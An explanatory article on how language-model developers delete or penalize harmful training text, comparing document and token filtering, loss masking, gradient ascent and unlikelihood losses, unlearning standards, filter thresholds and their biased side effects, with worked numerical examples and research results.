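# Penalizing versus deleting harmful training data, and the side effects of each

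## What a language model learns from a harmful document

A large language model generates text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of text that can run to trillions of words, most of them from the web. Some of that text is harmful, such as abuse, people's private details, or instructions for building a weapon. A developer who finds such text before training can delete it, which researchers usually call filtering. The developer can also keep the text and apply a penalty, meaning any training loss that lowers the probability the model gives to the harmful words. Either choice can also affect the model's fluency and its harmless knowledge closely related to the harmful material. The two differ in how easily someone can train the harm back in later.

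### Next-token training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the context "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and -0.5 for "that". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system writes text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the context and repeating.

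Training uses the same probabilities. The corpus already contains the true next token, so nobody has to label the data. If the model gives that token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$. In the toy case, the loss is about 0.8 if the next word is "all" and about 2.5 if it is "that".

Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the gradient on the logits for a single token as the predicted probabilities minus the target distribution, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other. When "all" is the true token, the gradient is -0.56 for "all" and 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 for the other three words. Subtracting these numbers from the logits, a far bigger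 step than anyone would take in practice, raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64 and lowers the other three. The gradient is large when the model gives the true token a low probability and shrinks almost to zero as that probability approaches 1.

A real training step changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights. Every prediction the model makes depends on the same weights, so a step on one passage also changes the predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes the size of this effect mainly to how similar the two examples are and how far the prediction on the training example was from its target. The effect lets a model apply what it learned from a virology paper to a biology exam, but it also means that penalizing the paper can make the model worse at biology.

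The training loss is computed the same way for harmful text as for any other text. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of what a model can learn from predicting the next word: that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, that the square root of 4 is 2, and, from enough sentences like "The professor said that he", that professors are men. A model learns from a harmful document in the same way, and may pick up some facts, a writing style, and a tendency to continue such text in kind.

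Researchers often measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to guessing among four equally likely tokens at every step, and lower is better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) use the loss on medical articles as a stand-in for medical ability. They admit that this test is slightly unfair because some of their interventions act directly on that loss, so they also gave their largest models exam questions.

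Pretraining is the long first training run over the corpus. Fine-tuning then continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, in the simplest case with the same loss. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions, for instance. But anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose weights are free to download) on any text, including text its developer removed from the pretraining corpus.

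### Four treatments of a harmful passage

In a forum thread, one user might insult another and a moderator might then explain why the comment breaks the rules. Ordinary training uses every token of the insult as a target, so each gradient step on the thread makes the insult more probable.

Deletion removes the thread from the corpus. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) writes this as the ordinary training objective, set to zero for any document that scores below a threshold on an automatic rating, so deleted documents contribute no gradient. The model still gives the insult some probability, but only because of what it learned from the rest of the corpus. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes filtering as providing "no explicit signal" about how the model should behave on the material it removes. Deletion also has an indirect effect,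 because developers tend to replace the lost training tokens. Korbak and colleagues repeated the remaining documents until the model had trained on the same number of tokens as it would have without deletion, which gives those documents more weight. Deletion also removes the moderator's reply along with the insult, unless the developer deletes parts of documents instead of whole ones.

Loss masking leaves the thread intact but computes no loss on the insult. The model is still trained to predict the moderator's reply with the insult in its context. To predict the reply well, it has to extract something useful from the insult, such as the fact that it is an insult. The gradient from the reply therefore shapes the model's internal representation of the insult, while no term in the loss rewards producing it. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and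 colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this asymmetry. Rathi and Radford see a possible drawback, since a developer who wants the model ignorant of a subject may not want it to form such representations at all. They therefore also tried replacing each unwanted token with a placeholder, which hides the content but leaves gaps in the context.

A penalty computes a loss on the insult that shrinks as the insult becomes less probable. Gradient ascent, the crudest version, reverses the ordinary training step, while an unlikelihood loss has less effect as the probability approaches zero. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability the insult loses must go to other tokens, and the penalty alone does not determine which. Whether the model also learns from the moderator's reply depends on the set-up. Wang and colleagues, in one variant, penalize the harmful tokens and train on the surrounding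 ones as usual, whereas Glarou and Jaggi apply gradient ascent to whole documents.

| Treatment | Harmful tokens in the context? | Signal on the harmful tokens | Can later tokens make use of them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Raises their probability | Yes |
| Deletion | No | None | No |
| Loss masking | Yes | None | Yes |
| Penalty | Yes | Lowers their probability | Only if the developer trains on the later tokens as usual |

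### Knowing and doing

A developer may want a model not to know something or not to do something, and the literature often doesn't distinguish these goals. For example, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of unlearning as making a system forget "specific knowledge or behaviors".

Weapons biology is the usual example of harmful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted training documents about dual-use biology, which is research with both peaceful and hostile applications. They tested the resulting models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam that uses harmless questions to estimate dangerous knowledge. The hope is that nobody can extract this knowledge from the weights because the model never learned it. Training a model to refuse doesn't meet this standard, because anyone with the weights can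 train the refusal away.

Abuse is a problem of behavior, so the developer wants a model that recognizes insults but doesn't write them. A content moderation tool has to understand the comments it removes, and Jurafsky and Martin note that models pretrained on toxicity-filtered data are worse at detecting toxicity. Loss masking therefore looks attractive for abuse but doubtful for weapons biology. A penalty is also easier to justify for behavior than for knowledge, because it changes the probability that the model produces certain text. Low probability on a passage is weak evidence that the model has lost the underlying fact, which it may still state in a paraphrase or in another language.

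Neither aim has a clear boundary. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that should forget bomb-making must lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. Barez and colleagues worry that a model could reconstruct removed knowledge by combining harmless pieces it kept. Removing knowledge also does not by itself control behavior, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

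Much of the controlled work on knowledge uses a substitute for the dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they chose medicine as the target domain, the knowledge the model should lack. They used biology as the closest retained domain, the subject most like the target that the developer wants the model to keep. Glarou and Jaggi use the same pair.

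### During pretraining or afterwards

Deleting a document only works before the model has trained on it. Developers can apply a penalty before or after that training, but the penalty has to achieve something different in each case.

Glarou and Jaggi apply the penalty during pretraining. In their main set-up, they take one gradient-ascent step on medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps on a corpus from which they have already deleted the medical text. The regular penalties interrupt any learning about medicine, and the ordinary steps between them may repair damage the penalty does to the model's other abilities.

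Post-hoc unlearning starts from a finished model that has learned the target domain. The developer can apply gradient ascent here too, or a method such as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes the network's internal activations on target text toward a random vector. This takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, and a developer who discovers the problem late has no other option except retraining. Rathi and Radford argue that it is also the harder task, because pretraining instills abilities more or less indiscriminately and it is difficult to remove just one from the resulting network.

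Wang and colleagues call their method a pretraining method, but to save computing power they started from a late checkpoint of an existing model, OLMo 1B, and reran only the last four billion tokens of its training with toxic Reddit comments mixed in. The network had largely formed by then, so their results may not carry over to a model trained with the penalty from the start.

### What counts as success

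Researchers judge all these methods by how much harmful output the model produces, how fluent it is, how much related knowledge it keeps, and how hard it is to recover the harmful behavior or knowledge. For a behavior such as abuse, they measure harmful output by sampling text from the model and scoring it with a classifier. For knowledge, they use exam questions or the loss on text from the target domain.

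That score means little without a check on fluency, usually the loss on ordinary text, because a model that has collapsed into repeating one word also produces no insults. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that unlearning can always be "effective" in this sense if it removes so much that the model produces nothing useful.

Spillover is damage to nearby knowledge or to anything else the developer wants to keep. Because a training step on one example also affects similar examples, spillover from medicine should reach biology well before philosophy. An average over all subjects could easily hide this damage, so nearby knowledge needs to be measured separately.

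Recovery cost is the amount of later fine-tuning needed to bring performance in the target domain back to a stated level. Glarou and Jaggi set that level at the loss an unfiltered model reaches on PubMed, a collection of biomedical articles, and count the PubMed tokens a filtered or penalized model needs to get there. They give the attacker the learning rate and schedule that work fastest, because a poorly tuned attack would make any defense look effective. Other groups count training steps or choose a different target level, so raw recovery costs from different papers are rarely comparable.

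### The retrained model as the standard

It is hard to define how a model should behave once it has "forgotten" a document. The usual standard is to compare it with a model that was never trained on that document. Such a model can still answer some questions about the document correctly by inferring the contents from its other training data, so forgetting does not require zero correct answers. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence should be removed. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution over models as training from scratch on $D$ without $F$, and approximate if the two distributions are within some chosen distance of each other. This standard is appealing because data that were absent from training cannot have affected the weights.

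Yoon and colleagues show why this comparison is needed. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use and must then remove their influence. If the developer only tests whether the model still answers the questions in that dataset, a model that refuses to answer any of them will pass, even though it may have kept a general skill it gained from the solutions. To find out how much of that skill the model would have had anyway, the developer must compare it with a model retrained without the solutions.

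Retraining has problems as a standard. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) treats it as computationally intractable for large language models, which is why approximate methods exist. Retraining also depends on what the developer includes in $F$. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman but leave in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and the retrained model might still produce something very like the character.

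Methods that use only gradients from the forget set, such as gradient ascent, face a further difficulty because they have no information about the model's training history. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers two models that went through the same training stages in a different order and so ended with slightly different weights. It proves that, in a simplified linear setting, gradient ascent on the same forget set makes the two models' predictions diverge exponentially with the number of steps, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. Real models are also trained in stages, so the result is relevant to them, but the proof covers only the linear case.

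Deletion before pretraining meets the standard by construction, at least for the documents the filter catches, because the filtered model is the retrained model. Penalties can miss the standard, since a weak one leaves the data's influence in place and a strong one can make harmful text less probable than it would be for a model that had never seen any. The second outcome is an error for privacy law, but it may be what a developer wants for weapons biology, and Glarou and Jaggi explicitly try to go further than deletion. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match the retrained model and call other methods suppression, editing or refusal, depending on what they do. Common usage is looser, and gradient ascent and RMU are both still called unlearning.

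## How deletion works and what it costs

Nobody can read a corpus of trillions of words, so developers rely on software to find the harmful documents. The software misses some harmful documents and removes some harmless ones. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and both affect the finished model.

### The filtering pipeline

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a filter they built at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

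A developer first has to write down what counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues used a "constitution", a written description of the content to flag. The boundary can be fairly arbitrary. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine from a corpus, their definition covered virology, neurology and human physiology but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. A working filter would therefore remove text about viruses but could leave text about the epidemics they cause.

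Running a large language model over every document would take too much compute, so it makes sense to screen the documents with a simpler method first. A word list takes the least compute. Chen and colleagues listed names associated with CBRN weapons and scored each document by how densely those names occurred. FastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighboring words, takes a little more. Either method can rule out a harmless page, such as one of cake recipes, with very little compute. But a word list can give much the same score to instructions for making a nerve agent and a newspaper report of an attack with one, so the documents it flags need a closer look.

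A trained classifier then gives each document a harmfulness score. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers, including a small language model fine-tuned on labeled examples and a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the constitution. They also trained a "canary" model on harmful documents and flagged any text that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. They had no labeled documents for testing, so they had Claude write harmless ones based on ordinary science questions and harmful ones based on questions from the WMDP weapons exam. The large prompted model did best on this test, and the small fine-tuned one came a close second. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they scanned everything with the small one and tried the word list as an addition to it instead of as a first screen.

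The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. The smaller corpus makes the effect of deletion harder to measure, because a model trained on less text may be worse at everything. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, so that it contained as many examples as the unfiltered one. Korbak and colleagues instead repeated the surviving documents.

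### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a corpus contains a million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the effects of different thresholds.

| Remove documents scoring above | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless lost | Harmful share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 31% |
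| 0.1 | 9,900 | 100 | 150,000 | 6% |

The last column is the filter's precision. Its recall, the share of all harmful documents that it removes, is 70% at a threshold of 0.9, 90% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.1. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes nine harmless documents for each additional harmful one. Lowering it again to 0.1 removes about 144 for each.

A classifier for weapons biology is also more likely to flag a microbiology textbook than a travel guide, so the harmless documents lost are disproportionately about biology. If the corpus has 40,000 harmless biology documents and biology accounts for half of the false alarms, the middle threshold removes only 2% of all harmless text but a quarter of the harmless biology.

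Researchers often summarize precision and recall in a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean. In the example it is 0.74 at the highest threshold, 0.46 at the middle one and 0.12 at the lowest. Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 for most of their experiments. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a developer worried about weapons may care far more about recall. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes favoring recall for an image generator from 2022. The company set its thresholds low enough to remove nearly all violent and sexual images, reasoning that it could teach the model more later but would struggle to remove what it had already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images broke no rule.

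A classifier can score well on a test set but have low precision on a real corpus, because harmful documents are rare there. For example, suppose a classifier finds 95% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 95% of the documents it flags are harmful. In the corpus above, it would remove 9,500 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so only 16% of the documents it removed would be harmful.

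### Anthropic's test on weapons knowledge

Chen and colleagues measured the filter's effects by training pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They tested harmful knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. They tested the subjects closest to it that the filter was meant to keep with ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam. They also tested mathematics, general knowledge, prose and code.

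At the selected threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. None of the scores on harmless subjects fell significantly at that threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy across thresholds.

This is decent evidence that deletion can target weapons knowledge, but the effect is small in absolute terms. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. Chen and colleagues also chose the filter and threshold after seeing results on these same exams, so the outcome may look slightly better than it would on new questions. They didn't test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

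Chen and colleagues also tried adding the word list to the small classifier, but this gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents with dangerous names in them. A two-step filter that combined the small classifier with the large prompted one was worse than no filter. It raised the weapons score slightly, even though the large model had come first in the classifier test. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents in that test. They also suggest that harm is hard to specify in a prompt and easier for a model to learn from labeled examples. Their classifier scores predicted poorly which filter would work, and they only found out by training models.

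### Deleting documents or deleting tokens

A document filter keeps or discards a whole page, even if only one paragraph is harmful. Rathi and Radford measured the effect of this for medical text in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. Removing the flagged documents would therefore discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave some medical text in more than half of the original documents.

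They instead filtered individual tokens, which requires a label for every token. They produced the labels with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which match recognizable topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features. They then extended the label to adjacent tokens with weaker activation, so that the filter would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" could belong to virology or to computer security.

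One study compared an unfiltered baseline with document removal, loss masking and token removal, which here means replacing medical tokens with a placeholder. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (network weights).

Rathi and Radford express the results as a slowdown in effective compute, which is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 times with document removal and over 7,000 times with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with scale. In this kind of training, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered models would have had about 330 million parameters for document removal and 20 million for token removal.

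Those ratios sound more dramatic than the differences in loss, because loss falls so slowly as compute rises that even a moderate gap corresponds to a very large ratio. Exam scores are easier to interpret. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Their scores did not drop noticeably in non-scientific subjects or in science outside biology and medicine, though token filtering slightly reduced the biology score.

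Rathi and Radford also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Document removal made the answers somewhat worse, and token filtering made them much worse. They report the fall in correctness as tenfold in one part of the paper and up to twentyfold in another. In the sample answers on how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained after document removal also named food as the source but gave the wrong bacteria, such as *Salmonella*. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

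Token filtering could have achieved this simply by removing more text, so Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds and trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. At the same level of medical ignorance, token filtering consistently did less damage to performance on biology than document filtering. This is the paper's strongest argument for token filtering, because the comparison doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. The main disadvantage is that tokens are harder to label than documents.

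Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens from a model's training data made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with medical documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse by distinguishing the kinds of token it has trained on from the kinds it hasn't. This wouldn't work for toxic language, which mostly uses familiar words, and that would explain why toxicity filtering makes models worse at recognizing abuse.

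### Learning from what passes the filter

The gap between document and token removal probably comes largely from medical passages inside documents that passed the filter. Language models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases quoted in its English training pages.

Classifier mistakes have a similar effect. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of a classifier's labels to simulate a worse one, and found that even a small rise in a low error rate made filtering much less effective. Once the error rate was high, further mistakes mattered less. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold until the filter removes nearly all of the target text, along with much of the other text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects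 from what remains. In their experiments this approach worked better as models grew, but at any given size the more aggressive filters reduced performance in all areas.

The developer wants to remove whatever text makes the model better at medicine, but even a perfect classifier would find only text about medicine. Although the two overlap heavily, a chemistry lesson might improve a model's knowledge of how drugs work without mentioning a drug. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their filter could miss influential text of this kind.

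They also warn that the benefit of scale might reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the handful of examples that deletion misses, or from a few documents it finds with a search tool. Their experiments can't rule this out because their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

Filtering also works much better when it covers the whole of training. When Rathi and Radford began loss masking only after 40% of training, it was about ten times less effective than when they applied it from the start.

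### A released model: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company kept general coding skills but removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from its reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward the model for succeeding. Moonshot then tested the model on tasks that involve exploiting real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of them, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

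The deletion doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3, so it kept about five-sixths of the improvement. Deletion was much less effective here than in Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, where scores were near chance. One likely reason is that attacking software requires many of the same skills as writing and debugging it, and Moonshot deliberately kept the data that teaches those skills, whereas medicine depends more on facts that appear mainly in medical text.

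The timing of the deletion may be another reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the similar sizes of K3 and K3.1 Pro that they share the same base and differ mainly in their later training. If so, the deletion could not affect what K3 had already learned about hacking during pretraining, and Rathi and Radford's experiment with late filtering would predict a modest effect.

Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of not releasing open weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability, and the deletion seems to have achieved that. In Moonshot's own comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that rival to below it. The cuts appear to have done little harm to ordinary programming, since the released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus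 5.5. The proper comparison, though, would be with a score for the version without the cuts.

### Which harmless text is lost

Filters for abuse and sexual content can remove text about some groups more often than text about others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured this for seven filters. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, found the people named in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Their post-colonial category includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They counted how many mentions of these people each filter would remove.

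| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for the C4 corpus | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
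| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, although the difference is negligible for Perspective. Sexual vocabulary explains part of the pattern. The words that most often triggered the C4 list include "sex", "porn" and "nude". Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, although it is not one of their most common occupations in the samples. Some matches were plainly mistakes, such as "married to", which was among the phrases that most often triggered the HateBase list.

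The choice of filter also determines which kind of harm a developer removes. Of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. The last two filters in the table keep pages that resemble a supposedly high-quality source, without checking for harm, and they removed more mentions of men. The OpenWebText version discarded 45% of sentences but kept 69.3% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of the corpus after filtering than before.

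Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with Wikidata entries, a database that overrepresents men and Westerners, and they didn't train any models on the filtered text. DALL·E 2 is the best-documented early case of how filtering affects a model. OpenAI compared two versions of an earlier image generator, one trained on all the images and one trained after filtering. The unfiltered model drew more men than women when asked for pictures of "a ceo", while the filtered model drew almost only men. This happened because the filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original images showed women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

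OpenAI compensated by giving extra weight to images similar to those the filters had removed. If a filter deletes 75% of dog pictures and 50% of cat pictures from an evenly divided dataset, doubling the loss on each remaining dog picture restores the balance. To find the weights, OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set received a weight of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. OpenAI kept this classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter affected. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

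Reweighting only works if enough suitable examples survive the filter, and it can't bring back the variety in the deleted ones. For the next version of the system, OpenAI made the filters less selective, which enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### Separating toxicity from corpus size

When a model trained on filtered data behaves differently, the cause could be the removal of harmful text in particular or simply having less text to train on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) includes a control that separates the two. BabyLMs are small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered. A full training run takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor, which made it practical for the researchers to repeat training with different corpora.

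Researchers found that 3.39% of the sentences in their corpus were toxic or hateful. They deleted all of these sentences from one version of the corpus and the same number of non-toxic sentences from a control version. They then tested each model's grammar and basic knowledge of the world, and measured its bias by how often it preferred a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that contradicted the stereotype.

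Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and made the model slightly worse at language. Deleting non-toxic sentences hurt language performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much. The lost performance therefore seems to come from having less text, while the fall in bias comes mostly from removing the toxicity. This supports replacing deleted documents, since fresh text should make up for the lost performance without bringing back the bias.

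The researchers also tried keeping nearly all the text. They had a larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrite the toxic sentences to remove the toxicity, and discarded only the 0.42% that it could not clean up. Performance rose slightly, as expected if missing text was the problem. But bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried some of Llama's biases into the corpus.

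These experiments tested for stereotypes in a model trained mainly to fill in missing words, so they don't show that deletion reduces abusive output from a model that writes text. Their results are compatible with what happened to DALL·E 2, because Trhlik and colleagues measured how a model associates groups with stereotypes, while OpenAI measured how often a group appeared. Deleting toxic text about women could reduce a model's stereotypes about them and also make them appear less often in its output.

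## How gradient ascent and unlikelihood penalties move probability

Researchers developed the two most common penalties, the unlikelihood loss and gradient ascent, to solve other problems.

### Where the losses came from

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* to reduce repetition. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by always choosing the most likely word. About 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They then added a second term to the ordinary loss. For every word that had already appeared in the passage, unless it was the true next word, they added $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that word. Repeats fell to 28%, then to 6% after 1,500 further updates, some of which penalized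 repeated phrases in the model's own output. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. The penalized words were harmless, but the same formula works for any token a developer wants to make less likely. Welleck and colleagues also mention a related method, negative training, which He and Glass had used against malicious replies in dialogue systems.

Gradient ascent was introduced to language models as a privacy measure. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted to remove a person's data on request without retraining the model. They reversed the sign of the ordinary loss on the text to be forgotten. They tested this on GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with 200-token passages that were fairly easy to extract. A passage counted as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than an average passage it had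 never seen. The larger models lost little or no performance on standard tests.

Yao, Xu and Liu (*Large Language Model Unlearning*, 2023) used gradient ascent on harmful replies, a technique borrowed from work on classifiers. They argued that it suits a developer with little money, because examples of bad replies are cheap to collect from user reports, while good replies often need human writers. With only bad examples, though, the developer can't train the model on what to write instead. Yao and colleagues accepted this and counted even a nonsensical answer to a harmful prompt as a success.

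### One step on the logits

Suppose the next token in a harmful passage has probability $p$, and every other token $k$ has probability $p_k$. An ordinary training step raises the harmful token's logit in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers each other logit in proportion to $p_k$. Gradient ascent reverses both changes. With step size $\eta$, the logits $z$ change by

$$\Delta z_{\text{harmful}} = -\eta\,(1-p), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k .$$

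For the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, the chain rule gives the gradient. The loss changes with $p$ at a rate of $1/(1-p)$. The probability $p$ changes with the harmful token's own logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, and with any other logit at a rate of $-p\,p_k$. Multiplying these rates and stepping downhill gives

$$\Delta z_{\text{harmful}} = -\eta\,p, \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\,p_k\,\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

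The unlikelihood penalty changes each logit by $p/(1-p)$ times as much as gradient ascent does, where $p$ is the model's probability for the penalized token. The two penalties therefore push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength.

| Probability of the harmful token | Fall in its logit under ascent | Fall in its logit under unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
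| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on text the model would almost never produce and weakest on text it is very likely to produce. At a probability of 0.9, unlikelihood pushes nine times as hard as ascent, while at 0.01, ascent pushes 99 times as hard as unlikelihood. Ascent also has no natural end point, because its loss, $\log p$, can fall forever, whereas the unlikelihood loss, $-\log(1-p)$, can't go below zero. Long runs of ascent can therefore make a model collapse.

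Welleck and colleagues combined the unlikelihood loss with the ordinary loss, which trains the model on the true next word at each position and lowers the logit of every other token by $p_k$. If the two terms have equal weight, their effects on an unrelated token cancel when the penalized word has a probability of 0.5. Above 0.5, the unrelated token's logit rises. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticizes the word-by-word version of the loss because it can make irrelevant words more likely in this way. When a developer penalizes a harmful document, the true next token is the penalized one, so no ordinary loss term offsets the rise at that position.

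### A four-token example

Suppose 100 documents begin with the same words. The next token is harmful in 20 of them, and in the rest it is one of three harmless tokens, which appear 70, 8 and 2 times. A model that has learned these frequencies gives the harmful token a probability of 0.20 and the harmless tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.08 and 0.02.

A gradient-ascent step of size 1 changes the four logits by +0.70, -0.80, +0.08 and +0.02. Each new probability is the old one multiplied by *e* raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the sum of these products, which is 1.607. Unlikelihood scales each logit change by $p/(1-p)$, which is 0.2/0.8, so every change is a quarter as large. If a developer instead deletes the 20 harmful documents and trains again on the remaining 80, the frequencies become 70/80, 8/80 and 2/80.

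| Token | Before | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Deletion and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harmless | 0.70 | 0.877 | 0.759 | 0.875 |
| Harmful | 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Uncommon harmless | 0.08 | 0.054 | 0.074 | 0.10 |
| Rare harmless | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.025 |

Ascent and deletion happen to give the common token almost the same probability, but they affect the other two harmless tokens very differently. Deletion multiplies the probability of every surviving token by 1.25, while ascent cuts the probabilities of the uncommon and rare tokens by about a third. Under ascent, the common token gains 0.177, with 0.144 coming from the harmful token and 0.033 from the uncommon and rare ones. Unlikelihood also lowers the probabilities of those two tokens, but by less.

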